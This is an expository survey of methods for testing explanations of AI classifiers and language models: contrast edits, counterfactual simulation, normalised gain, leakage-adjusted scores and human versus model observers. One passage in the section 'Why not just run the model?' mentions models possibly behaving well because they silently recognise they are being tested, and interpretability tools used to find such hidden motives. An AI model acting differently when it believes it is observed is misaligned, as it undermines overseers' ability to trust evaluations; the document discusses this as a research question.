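Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, faced the same problem with theories of human vision. They treated neural networks as rival theories and tested how well each predicted people's judgements about images. Networks that label images accurately must mostly agree on ordinary test images, so those images are little help in finding which network works most like a person. For example, a network might distinguish pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with their phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It would agree with people on most photographs, even though people don't use those traces to tell the animals apart.

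Golan and colleagues therefore generated images that two networks classify differently. For networks A and B and labels y_a and y_b, the simplest version of their score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(y_a | x), p_B(y_b | x) }

where p_A(y_a | x) is the probability that A gives to label y_a. The score is high only if A is confident of one label and B is confident of the other. Whatever people then answer, at least one network has predicted them wrongly. Sometimes both have. Many images that made two standard networks detect different handwritten digits did not look like digits to people at all.

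*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) tests how well six neural networks predict people's judgements of how different two faces look. The networks had the same design but different training. On randomly or systematically sampled pairs of faces, no network did significantly better than all the others. On pairs selected to make the networks disagree, one network did significantly better than the other five. A second selection gave the same result.

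Applying these findings to explanations of AI models is part of the reconstruction, but the arithmetic is general. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the predictions that follow from two explanations for an input x. When h₁(x) = h₂(x), both predictions are right or both are wrong, so the input cannot change the difference between the explanations' scores. If the predictions differ on a share d of ordinary inputs, about dn of n random inputs can separate the explanations. Getting 40 such inputs takes about 400 random inputs when d is 10% and about 4,000 when d is 1%.

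Researchers could also search a large collection for inputs on which the explanations disagree, such as reviews of gripping horror films. However, those reviews may be longer than reviews of dull horror films, or come from different writers, and either difference might affect the output. An edited review shares nearly all its text with its pivot, so any difference between the two outputs must come from the edit.

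Choosing edits this way is compatible with Gardner and colleagues' advice against writing them with a model in the loop, because it requires the predictions that follow from each explanation but not the tested model's outputs. Researchers can finish all the edits before they run the model on any of them.

### The model's output replaces the gold label

When a contrast item tests an explanation, the reference answer is the model's own output instead of the gold label, so the explanation passes if h(x′) = f(x′). *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the reference answer equivalently for question answering, as y_cf = M(x_cf), where M is the model and x_cf is the input with a changed question.

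For "A gripping horror film with a clever plot", whose gold label is positive, there are four possible results.

| Model's output | Observer's prediction | Result for the model | Result for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | right | right |
| positive | negative | right | wrong |
| negative | positive | wrong | wrong |
| negative | negative | wrong | right |

The test therefore scores the explanation on whether the observer predicted the model's answer, regardless of whether that answer was correct.

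Observers need to know that their task is to predict the model's answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a language model acting as observer is asked to predict another model's answer and told that this model is sometimes wrong. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that explicitly telling observers to simulate the model generally lowered their scores. On IMDb reviews, the observers' predictions matched the gold label nearly 100% of the time, with or without explanations, apparently because they were classifying the reviews themselves.

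An observer who always predicts the gold label is right whenever the model is correct, so with a 95% accurate model it would score about 95% on random inputs without learning anything from the explanation. Poché and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, which reduces this observer's score to 50%, and they recommend over-sampling the model's errors. *Evaluating Explainable AI* used a similar balance with human observers. Gold labels aren't used to score the predictions, but they help researchers choose inputs.

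### Why some edits should keep the correct label

Most edits in a contrast set change the gold label, which suits a test of the model. A test of an explanation also needs edits that leave the gold label unchanged. If a classifier follows genre, editing only the opinion in a review changes the gold label but not the output. The output does change when only the genre is edited, even though the gold label stays the same.

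If researchers used only the opinion edits, the classifier's output would never change, and an observer who always predicted "no change" would get every item right without knowing that genre mattered. With only the genre edits, an observer could do equally well by always predicting a change. Using both kinds in equal numbers limits either strategy to 50% accuracy.

A test generally needs some edits that change the model's output and some that do not. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the model kept its original output on about half of the edited inputs. Karvonen and colleagues also include edits that had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. An investigating model tried these edits because they looked promising, so an observer cannot dismiss them as obviously irrelevant.

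### A classifier that follows genre

Suppose the film-review classifier outputs "negative" for every review of a horror film and "positive" for every review of a romantic film, while the gold labels depend only on the reviewer's opinion. One explanation is that the classifier's output depends on the reviewer's opinion, and a rival explanation is that it depends on the film's genre.

In a random sample of 100 reviews, 90 are either unfavourable reviews of horror films or favourable reviews of romantic films, so the two cues agree and both explanations predict the classifier's output correctly. In the other 10, the cues conflict and only "genre decides" predicts the output correctly. "Opinion decides" is therefore correct for 90 of the 100 reviews, and a researcher who tested it alone might well accept it.

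The researcher now takes 40 reviews in which the cues agree. In 20 of them, the researcher changes only the opinion, so "A dull horror film with a tired plot" becomes "A gripping horror film with a clever plot". The classifier still outputs "negative", but "opinion decides" predicts "positive". In the other 20, the researcher changes only the genre, which would turn the same review into "A dull romantic film with a tired plot". The classifier switches to "positive", but "opinion decides" predicts "negative".

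| Inputs | Number | Right under "opinion decides" | Right under "genre decides" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reviews in which the cues agree | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Random reviews in which the cues conflict | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Edits to the opinion only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Edits to the genre only | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The gap between the explanations grows from 10 in 100 random reviews to 40 in 40 edited ones. "Opinion decides" always predicts the gold label, so it matches the classifier's output only when the classifier is right, which is on 90% of the random reviews and none of the edited ones.

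"Opinion decides" scores 0 out of 40 because every edit creates a conflict between the cues. It is still useful on ordinary reviews, where it is right 90% of the time. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* makes the same point about its selected face pairs, on which accuracy is a way to compare models and not an absolute measure of any of them.

Real classifiers rarely follow one rule perfectly, but edits still test explanations better than random reviews do. Suppose the classifier follows genre in 80% of conflicts and opinion in the other 20%. On average, "genre decides" would then get 98 of the 100 random reviews right, and "opinion decides" would get 92. On the 40 edits, "genre decides" would get 32 right and "opinion decides" would get 8.

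### When either cue is enough

A feature can matter even if changing it leaves the output the same, and the argument doesn't hold in such cases. Suppose a different classifier outputs "negative" whenever a review contains a negative opinion or a horror theme. "A dull horror film with a tired plot" contains both. Changing only the opinion or only the genre leaves the output negative, because the remaining cue is enough to produce it.

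Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If something counts as a cause only when the effect would not have happened without it, then neither rock caused the bottle to break.

The next table compares four explanations of the classifier. The pivot is the dull horror film, for which the output is negative.

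| Edited review | Actual output | "Opinion decides" | "Genre decides" | "Neither matters" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping horror film with a clever plot | negative | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| A dull romantic film with a tired plot | negative | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| A gripping romantic film with a clever plot | positive | positive | positive | negative | positive |

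The explanation "neither matters" and the true explanation, "either is enough", both score perfectly on the two single edits. Only the joint edit, which changes both cues, separates them.

Starting from a different pivot also helps. If the pivot is the gripping romantic film, adding either a negative opinion or a horror theme changes the output to "negative". Mueller similarly recommends that experiments on a network's internal parts activate a part where it is inactive as well as switch it off where it is active. Four reviews cover every combination of two cues, but ten cues have 1,024 combinations, so researchers have to choose which to test.

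It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Mueller was writing mainly about internal parts of networks and noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When an output has several causes, their effects often add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. But redundancy is easy to find in text, as in Wiegreffe and Marasović's example of a review that conveys its verdict twice.

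Measuring the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels can reveal some of these causes. Suppose the log-odds of a negative output are −3 plus 6 for each negative cue. The probability of "negative" is then 99.99% with both cues, 95.3% with one and 4.7% with none. Removing one of the two cues lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 6, but calculating log-odds requires precise probabilities, which a model's provider may not release.

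In this classifier, a horror theme is sufficient for a negative output but not necessary, so an explanation that mentions only the horror theme does not let an observer predict the output without it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* describes a real case in which a classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. Anchor, a method that looks for words whose presence makes an output very likely, gave "bittersweet" as the explanation. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so Anchor's explanation did not cover it. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the explanation methods in the study predicted this.

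### What a perfect score leaves open

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A model that fails on a contrast set departs from the correct decision boundary, but a model that passes may still depart from it on untested inputs, because nobody can write and label every input near a pivot. A model's score is therefore only an upper limit on how well it matches the correct boundary around the pivots.

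Explanations have the same problem. In the genre example, "genre decides" correctly predicted the results of all 40 edits. But if every genre edit simply swapped the words "horror" and "romantic", the explanation "these two words decide" would also score 40 out of 40. A review that describes a haunted house without using the word "horror" might distinguish the two explanations, but only if somebody thought of writing it. An explanation can also predict better than its rivals and still be incomplete. In Golan and colleagues' experiments, none of the networks fully explained people's judgements, including the ones that predicted them best.

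If the 40 edits were a random sample from a defined collection, 40 correct predictions would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or about 7%, for the error rate on that collection. This limit would not apply to other kinds of edits.

When an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on a contrast item, the result rules out a rival explanation that predicted something else. On most random inputs, the rival would have predicted correctly too. Both kinds of test use a limited number of inputs, so they leave others untried.

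Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one counterexample can disprove an explanation, whereas proving it might require checking every possible input. But a single failure refutes only the claim that genre always decides the model's output, not the claim that it usually does. An explanation that is right about 38 of 40 edits is still much more useful than one that is right about 2.

### Models that compute differently but behave alike

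Edits can tell apart some models that behave alike on ordinary inputs. Of the two classifiers described earlier, one responds to "horror" and the other to "blood" and "scream", so removing "horror" from a review that also mentions blood would make their outputs differ. But no edit can tell apart two models that agree on every possible input, such as one that calculates its answers and one that looks up the same answers in a complete table. A prediction test would give a given explanation the same score for both models.

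One way to deal with this is to limit explanations to claims about behaviour that researchers can test by changing the input. Karvonen and colleagues use this definition, which excludes claims about the model's internal computation. Two models that always behave alike then have the same explanation, and that explanation is enough for someone who only wants to predict the output for the next review.

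Predicting a model's behaviour is not enough for someone who wants to repair the model by altering its internals. Predictions can still rule out mistakes, such as the wrong reading of the neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example. But passing such a test does not prove that a neuron works as described, so a claim about internal computation also needs evidence from inside the model.

### Why not just run the model?

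Anyone who can run the model on an edited input doesn't need an explanation to find out what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues accept this objection to their own test, saying that performing well on it "is not useful in itself". They did not let their observers change the input or the model's activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment.

Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so in its answer, that it was being tested. The AI company Anthropic has used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, on questions of this kind in its published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic mostly hedges in those reports about how far to trust the results,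 because it had no known answer to compare them with. A test made of questions of a similar form, but with known answers, can show whether a tool deserves any trust.

This reply depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in is only as good as the overlap between the causes that edited prompts can reveal and the causes people use the tools to find. They are somewhat optimistic because many of their edits depend on how the model represents its input internally, such as how it reads an ambiguous sentence. This link is plausible, but they have not measured it. We should therefore doubt that a tool can find hidden motives if it fails on edited prompts, though it may not find them even if it succeeds.

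A more practical reply is that running the model gives the output for only one edit, and only after somebody has thought of that edit. A researcher who never suspected the names "max" and "min" would have had no reason to change them. Karvonen and colleagues note that an explanation can suggest a cause the reader had not considered. But a prediction test does not measure this benefit, because the observer does not have to think of the edit.

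## Measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict

An observer can often predict a model's output without an explanation, so high accuracy alone does not show that the explanation helped. To find out, researchers compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. The result depends on which inputs they choose and what the observer already knows.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

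In a forward test, the observer predicts the model's output f(x) on an unedited input x. In a counterfactual test, the observer knows the output f(x) for a pivot x, with or without an explanation of that output, and predicts f(x′) for an edited version x′ of the pivot.

Forward tests differ in whether they explain the same output that people have to predict. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) showed people the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and asked which word the language model GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. In most conditions, people also saw highlights of the words that had influenced that prediction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal instead explained some inputs and tested people on others, so that an explanation could not reveal the answer.

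### What an observer can predict without an explanation

Suppose a classifier keeps its original output on 80 of 100 edited reviews. An observer who always predicts "no change" scores 80% without reading anything, so an observer who scores 78% with an explanation has done worse than this rule. When the numbers of changed and unchanged outputs are unequal, researchers can score the two groups separately and average the results. The "no change" observer then scores 100% on one group, 0% on the other and 50% overall.

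Real observers do tend to favour one prediction, either that the model will change its answer or that it will keep it. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers. On items where the explained model kept its answer, the observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations correct a bias in the observers. But any text that made observers more reluctant to predict a change would also reduce these errors, so researchers also need to know how accurate observers are when the model does change its answer.

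Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, studied the opposite tendency, in which observers predict that the model will repeat its original answer. Their observers usually did this less often after reading explanations, especially when the original answer was wrong. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but a model that gets one question wrong may give the same answer to the next. Observers should predict a repeated answer only when the model actually repeats it, which this measure doesn't check.

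An observer who can do the task also has an advantage. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of the edited reviews correctly, and an observer who simply judges each review gets 95% of the verdicts right. There are only two labels, so the observer predicts the output correctly when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, this happens in

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

of cases. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Poché and colleagues did, removes this advantage but takes more work as models improve. Collecting 100 wrong outputs takes about 1,000 edits if the model is 90% accurate and about 5,000 if it is 98% accurate.

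### Uplift and normalised gain

Let a₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it. The uplift is a₁ − a₀. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the uplift is 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

An observer who starts at 0.90 has less room to improve than one who starts at 0.70. Researchers can allow for this by measuring the fall in errors as a share of the original errors. The observer is wrong on a share 1 − a₀ of the items without the explanation and 1 − a₁ with it, so the fall is

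(1 − a₀) − (1 − a₁) = a₁ − a₀

Dividing by the original error rate gives

normalised gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

In the example, this is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. Mayne and colleagues use the same formula and call the result normalised simulatability gain. A value of 1 means the observer predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation makes no difference, and a negative value means it misleads the observer.

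The normalised gain shows only the net effect. If errors per 100 items fall from 30 to 21, the explanation may have corrected 9 predictions, or it may have corrected 15 and introduced 6 new errors. The measure is also unreliable when a₀ is high. An observer whose accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.965 also has a normalised gain of 0.30, but on a test of 200 items that is only three more correct predictions.

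The result also depends on what the observer sees in the condition without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues normally show the original question, the model's answer to it and the changed question. In an additional test on the Qwen 3 models, they showed only the changed question. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, then went from the lowest gain in the family to the highest. It gave almost the same answer to every question, so observers could learn a lot from seeing one answer, and the extra gain came from that answer rather than the explanation.

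Even a perfect explanation cannot bring a₁ to 1 if the model gives different answers to the same question on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this as an objection to faithfulness tests in general and argues that researchers should not treat a single run's output as definitive evidence. Researchers can measure the effect by running the model many times on each item. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time on average, the best possible observer scores 0.90. With a₀ at 0.70, the normalised gain cannot exceed 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Mayne and colleagues calculated limits of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 0.36 and 0.35, so inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall.

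### Leakage

An explanation leaks when an observer can work out the model's output from it without learning anything about how the model works. "The review is negative because its tone is negative" is an extreme example. Yin and Neubig argue that highlights are less likely to leak than written explanations, because highlights do not easily reveal the output.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measures leakage by giving an observer the explanation without the input. If the observer still predicts the output correctly, the explanation counts as leaking. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, which gives the answer away.

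Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on these common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on SNLI's sentence pairs. Because a good explanation often mentions the answer, Hase and colleagues kept the leaking explanations and calculated the uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking ones.

For each example i, let rᵢ(x, e) be 1 if the observer predicts the output correctly from the input and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let rᵢ(x) be the same for the input alone. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is then

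LAS₀ = average of rᵢ(x, e) − rᵢ(x) over the non-leaking explanations

LAS₁ = average of rᵢ(x, e) − rᵢ(x) over the leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On these, the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, while on the other 10 it falls from 60% to 50%. The ordinary uplift is 26 points, but the LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points.

A system can have high observer accuracy but a low LAS. Hase and colleagues trained several systems to answer questions and explain their answers. An observer given one system's explanations correctly predicted 93.7% of its SNLI outputs, but the system's LAS was −15.8 because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. Another system had almost the same observer accuracy, 93.9%, and a LAS of 0.6. Human explanations had a LAS of 4.3 on SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions.

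Giving the two groups equal weight has a drawback. If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score. A lucky guess also makes an explanation count as leaking, and lucky guesses are more common when there are few possible answers.

Counterfactual simulation largely avoids the problem, but only if the observer sees f(x) in both conditions, so that an explanation that reveals f(x) adds no information. Otherwise, an explanation that merely repeats f(x) will improve predictions whenever the edit leaves the output unchanged.

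### Five explanation methods tested on people

Hase and Bansal used both kinds of simulation to test explanations of two neural classifiers. One classifier labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used records of people's personal details to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers were 81% and 83% accurate. Hase and Bansal compared five methods:

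- LIME gives weights for five words or personal details.
- Anchor gives a rule under which the output is very likely to stay the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends in a different output.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of stored examples, along with the features that matter most to the similarity. It comes with its own classifier, which labels inputs by comparing them with these examples.
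- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took a second test with a different method and type of data. After excluding three participants' data, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests with 2,166 predictions.

The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with their gold labels and the model's outputs.
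2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its gold label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edit. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output.

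The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. The columns for reviews and income combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two columns combine both types of data.

| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
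| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant, those for LIME on income data and Prototype on counterfactual tests. If no method had any effect, about one result in 20 would still be significant by chance, so this is weak evidence for either method. The margins of error are also too wide to rule out useful effects from the other methods. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but they had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same items twice.

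All five methods had positive estimates in the counterfactual test, while three had negative estimates in the forward test. Memory may explain part of the difference. Some participants said they found it hard to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, whereas in the counterfactual test they could see the explanation.

In one counterfactual item, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and the classifier labelled both positive. LIME had given positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept. Among participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from 3 of 6 to 5 of 6.

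### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues tested the written explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two tasks. The models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several facts, and judged which of two replies to an online post people preferred. Because the tests date from 2023, the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the method.

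The model answered a question and explained its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote new questions related to the explanation, ten for each StrategyQA explanation and six for each explanation in the other task. An observer inferred the model's answers to the new questions, and Chen and colleagues compared these inferences with the model's actual answers.

Observers did not have to predict every answer. Chen and colleagues define the observer's inference as a function

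h : X → O ∪ {⊥}

where X is the set of inputs, O is the set of possible outputs and ⊥ means "cannot tell". If C is the set of new questions, C* contains those for which h(x′) is not ⊥. Precision is the share of C* on which the observer is right:

precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = f(x′)]

The sum runs over C*, and the bracket counts as 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

Generality measures how varied the questions in C* are:

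generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C*

Chen and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. The simplest divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so their similarity is 1/3. If C* contains only these two questions, generality is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Across explanations, generality was almost unrelated to precision.

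People disagree about what an explanation implies. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model explaining that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some observers thought they could use this explanation to predict the model's answer on whether turtles outlive sharks, because the model would compare lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation contains no information about turtles or sharks.

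To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told observers to give an answer only if the original question, answer and explanation entailed it. Observers could fill gaps with common knowledge but had to follow the explanation where it applied. For example, the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. Observers could not draw that conclusion from "omnivores can eat meat". This rule can penalise a consistent model. A model that classes pigs as non-omnivores can answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the observer's prediction will still be wrong.

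Chen and colleagues also checked whether precision could detect bad explanations. They took StrategyQA questions that the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4% for the normal explanations to 38.2% for the forced ones. Precision can therefore detect an explanation that argues for the wrong answer, but this does not show that it can distinguish between two reasonable explanations.

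The table gives precision for explanations that the model wrote before its answer, as step-by-step reasoning, and after it.

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

GPT-4's explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's on both tasks, by 5.5 and 6.5 points on average. Writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference to precision. The models were less accurate at choosing replies than on StrategyQA (66.7% against 75.9%), but their explanations for those choices were more precise (89.0% against 79.8%), so precision did not simply follow task accuracy.

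These figures correspond to a₁, and Chen and colleagues did not measure a₀. A precision of 0.82 would mean a normalised gain of 0.55 if observers scored 0.60 without the explanation, but only 0.10 if they scored 0.80.

Leaving out the "cannot tell" questions can also favour explanations that contain very little information. Suppose one explanation lets the observer answer 2 of 10 questions, both correctly, and another lets the observer answer 9, of which 8 are correct. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 89%. If the observer had to guess "yes" or "no" on the remaining questions, the expected scores would be 6 and 8.5 out of 10. This is why Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input. The problem matters for StrategyQA, where observers could infer an answer to only 58.7% of the generated questions. The questions also differed between explanations, because the models wrote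 them to suit each one.

### Why ratings cannot replace prediction

Ratings of explanations are much easier to collect than predictions, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Their participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 according to whether they showed "why the system thought what it did". For film reviews, the 95% interval for the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from a loss of 2.9 points in accuracy to a gain of 5.2, so a small relationship is still possible.

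Ratings of explanations might mislead. Hase and colleagues found that crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, but their ratings did not track how much an explanation improved the observer's predictions.

Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between precision and plausibility. They compared four explanations for each question, one from each combination of model and method, and the average correlation was 0.012 or 0.021, depending on the type of correlation. The annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so Chen and colleagues conclude that noise in the ratings does not explain the result. But precision is also noisy, because each score came from at most ten questions. The comparison could have missed a weak relationship, though it is unlikely to have missed a strong one.

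### People and models as observers

Language models can make far more predictions than people at the same cost, but they may not predict the way people do. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between observers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two observers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3 | A person and GPT-4 |
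|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement between people was low on the second task. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the observer on that task, even though it was also one of the two models they were testing. The higher precision of GPT-4's explanations there may partly reflect knowledge that the observer and the tested model shared. Shared knowledge cannot be the whole reason, because GPT-4's explanations were also more precise on StrategyQA, where people were the observers.

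Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5-Base, as their observer, then did the same task themselves for 600 examples. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the answer correlated with T5-Base's at 0.53. People could work out the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5-Base classed as non-leaking. Judgements of whether an explanation helped, hurt or made no difference correlated at only 0.29. Many explanations that misled T5-Base made no difference to people.

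People and models differed much more in Hong and Roth's experiment on StrategyQA. The accuracy of 28 people rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a gain small enough to be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and took it to mean that the model would call police work dangerous, but the model did not.

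Explanations raised a weaker model observer's scores by about 30 points on average, and a stronger one's by about 15. These models also had to judge whether they could infer an answer at all. On one type of question, the weaker model scored 40.5% without explanations, which is below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no, so part of its gain may have come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a model observer made the same prediction as people only about 60% of the time.

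Stronger observers usually gain less from an explanation because they predict better without it. The table shows this for the five observers in Mayne and colleagues' study, with normalised gains calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Observer | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 0.33 |
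| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 0.23 |

The last two observers made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, normalising does not appear to remove the effect of the observer, so gains measured with different observers should not be compared. Rankings were more stable, and the five observers largely agreed on which of 18 models gave the more helpful explanations, with a score of 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. However, the Gemma observer seemed to favour explanations from other Gemma models, which is a reason to include observers from several model families.

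People are the right observers when people will use the explanations, but studies with people are expensive. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions, and each estimate still had a margin of error of about 10 points. Halving that margin would have taken about four times as many predictions. A cheaper option is to use model observers for most of the test and check them against people on a sample, as Hase and colleagues did. Their sample of 600 examples still required 1,800 human responses, because people had to predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both.

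## Whether a single edit is a fair test

A prediction about an edited input is evidence for or against an explanation only if the edit changed what its writer meant to change. Suppose a researcher rewrites a horror review as a romance review, and the film-review classifier switches from negative to positive. The switch supports the explanation that genre decides the output if genre is the only relevant difference. If the rewrite also made the review warmer, the tone could have caused the switch. If the classifier often changes its output when someone merely rewords a review, the switch may have nothing to do with genre or tone.

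### Checking that the intended feature changed

Some edits don't change the feature they are meant to change. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) examines programs that rewrite review sentences to reverse their sentiment. One older program replaces decisive words with their opposites. It changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately" in a sentence about a player who had to rent a games console but can't wait to buy the game. The sentence was already positive before the edit and stayed positive after it.

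A classifier that follows opinion would return "positive" for both versions. But a researcher who assumed that the edit had changed the opinion would take "opinion decides" to predict a different label, and would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed.

Howard and colleagues read 50 edits from each of four programs, without knowing which program wrote each edit or the target sentiment. The sentiment had changed as intended in 24% and 28% of the edits from two older programs, and in 40% and 46% of those from two versions of their own program. They counted ungrammatical edits as failures.

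Whoever checks an edit should not be the person or model that wrote it. A person who knows what an edit was meant to say may miss that it says something else, and a language model may misread its own text the same way twice. When one model both writes and relabels an edit, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the new label shows how the model reads the text, not whether the correct label changed.

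Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied which models make good checkers. Five language models edited news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs to change the correct label. Fifteen models then judged the edits, and 90 people judged samples of 45. The models that agreed most with people came from a different family than the editor and had no extra training on the dataset. Models with that training were usually the most accurate on ordinary examples but poor checkers.

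Even the best checkers differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average in their estimates of the share of edits that had worked. The errors went in both directions. With one editing method, Qwen2.5-7B accepted about 86% of its own film-review edits, while people accepted 62% of their sample. On SNLI, people accepted every edit in the samples, while the models accepted far fewer. People's judgements are not a perfect standard either, since people agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.55).

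When an edit tests an explanation, the checker has to judge the feature that the explanation names. For the film reviews, a reader could see only the edited version and state its genre and verdict. The label flipping rate in *iFlip* (2026) instead measures how often edits change the tested model's output. Keeping only the edits that do so would remove every item on which the correct prediction is "no change".

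### Other changes that come with the edit

A confounded edit changes more than the feature it should test. Genre is hard to change alone because horror and romance reviews differ in vocabulary, length and tone. A language model asked for a romance version of "A dull horror film with a tired plot" might write "A rather slow romantic film whose gentle story never quite comes to life". As well as being about romance, this version is longer and its criticism is milder. If the tested model's output becomes positive, any of these differences could be the reason.

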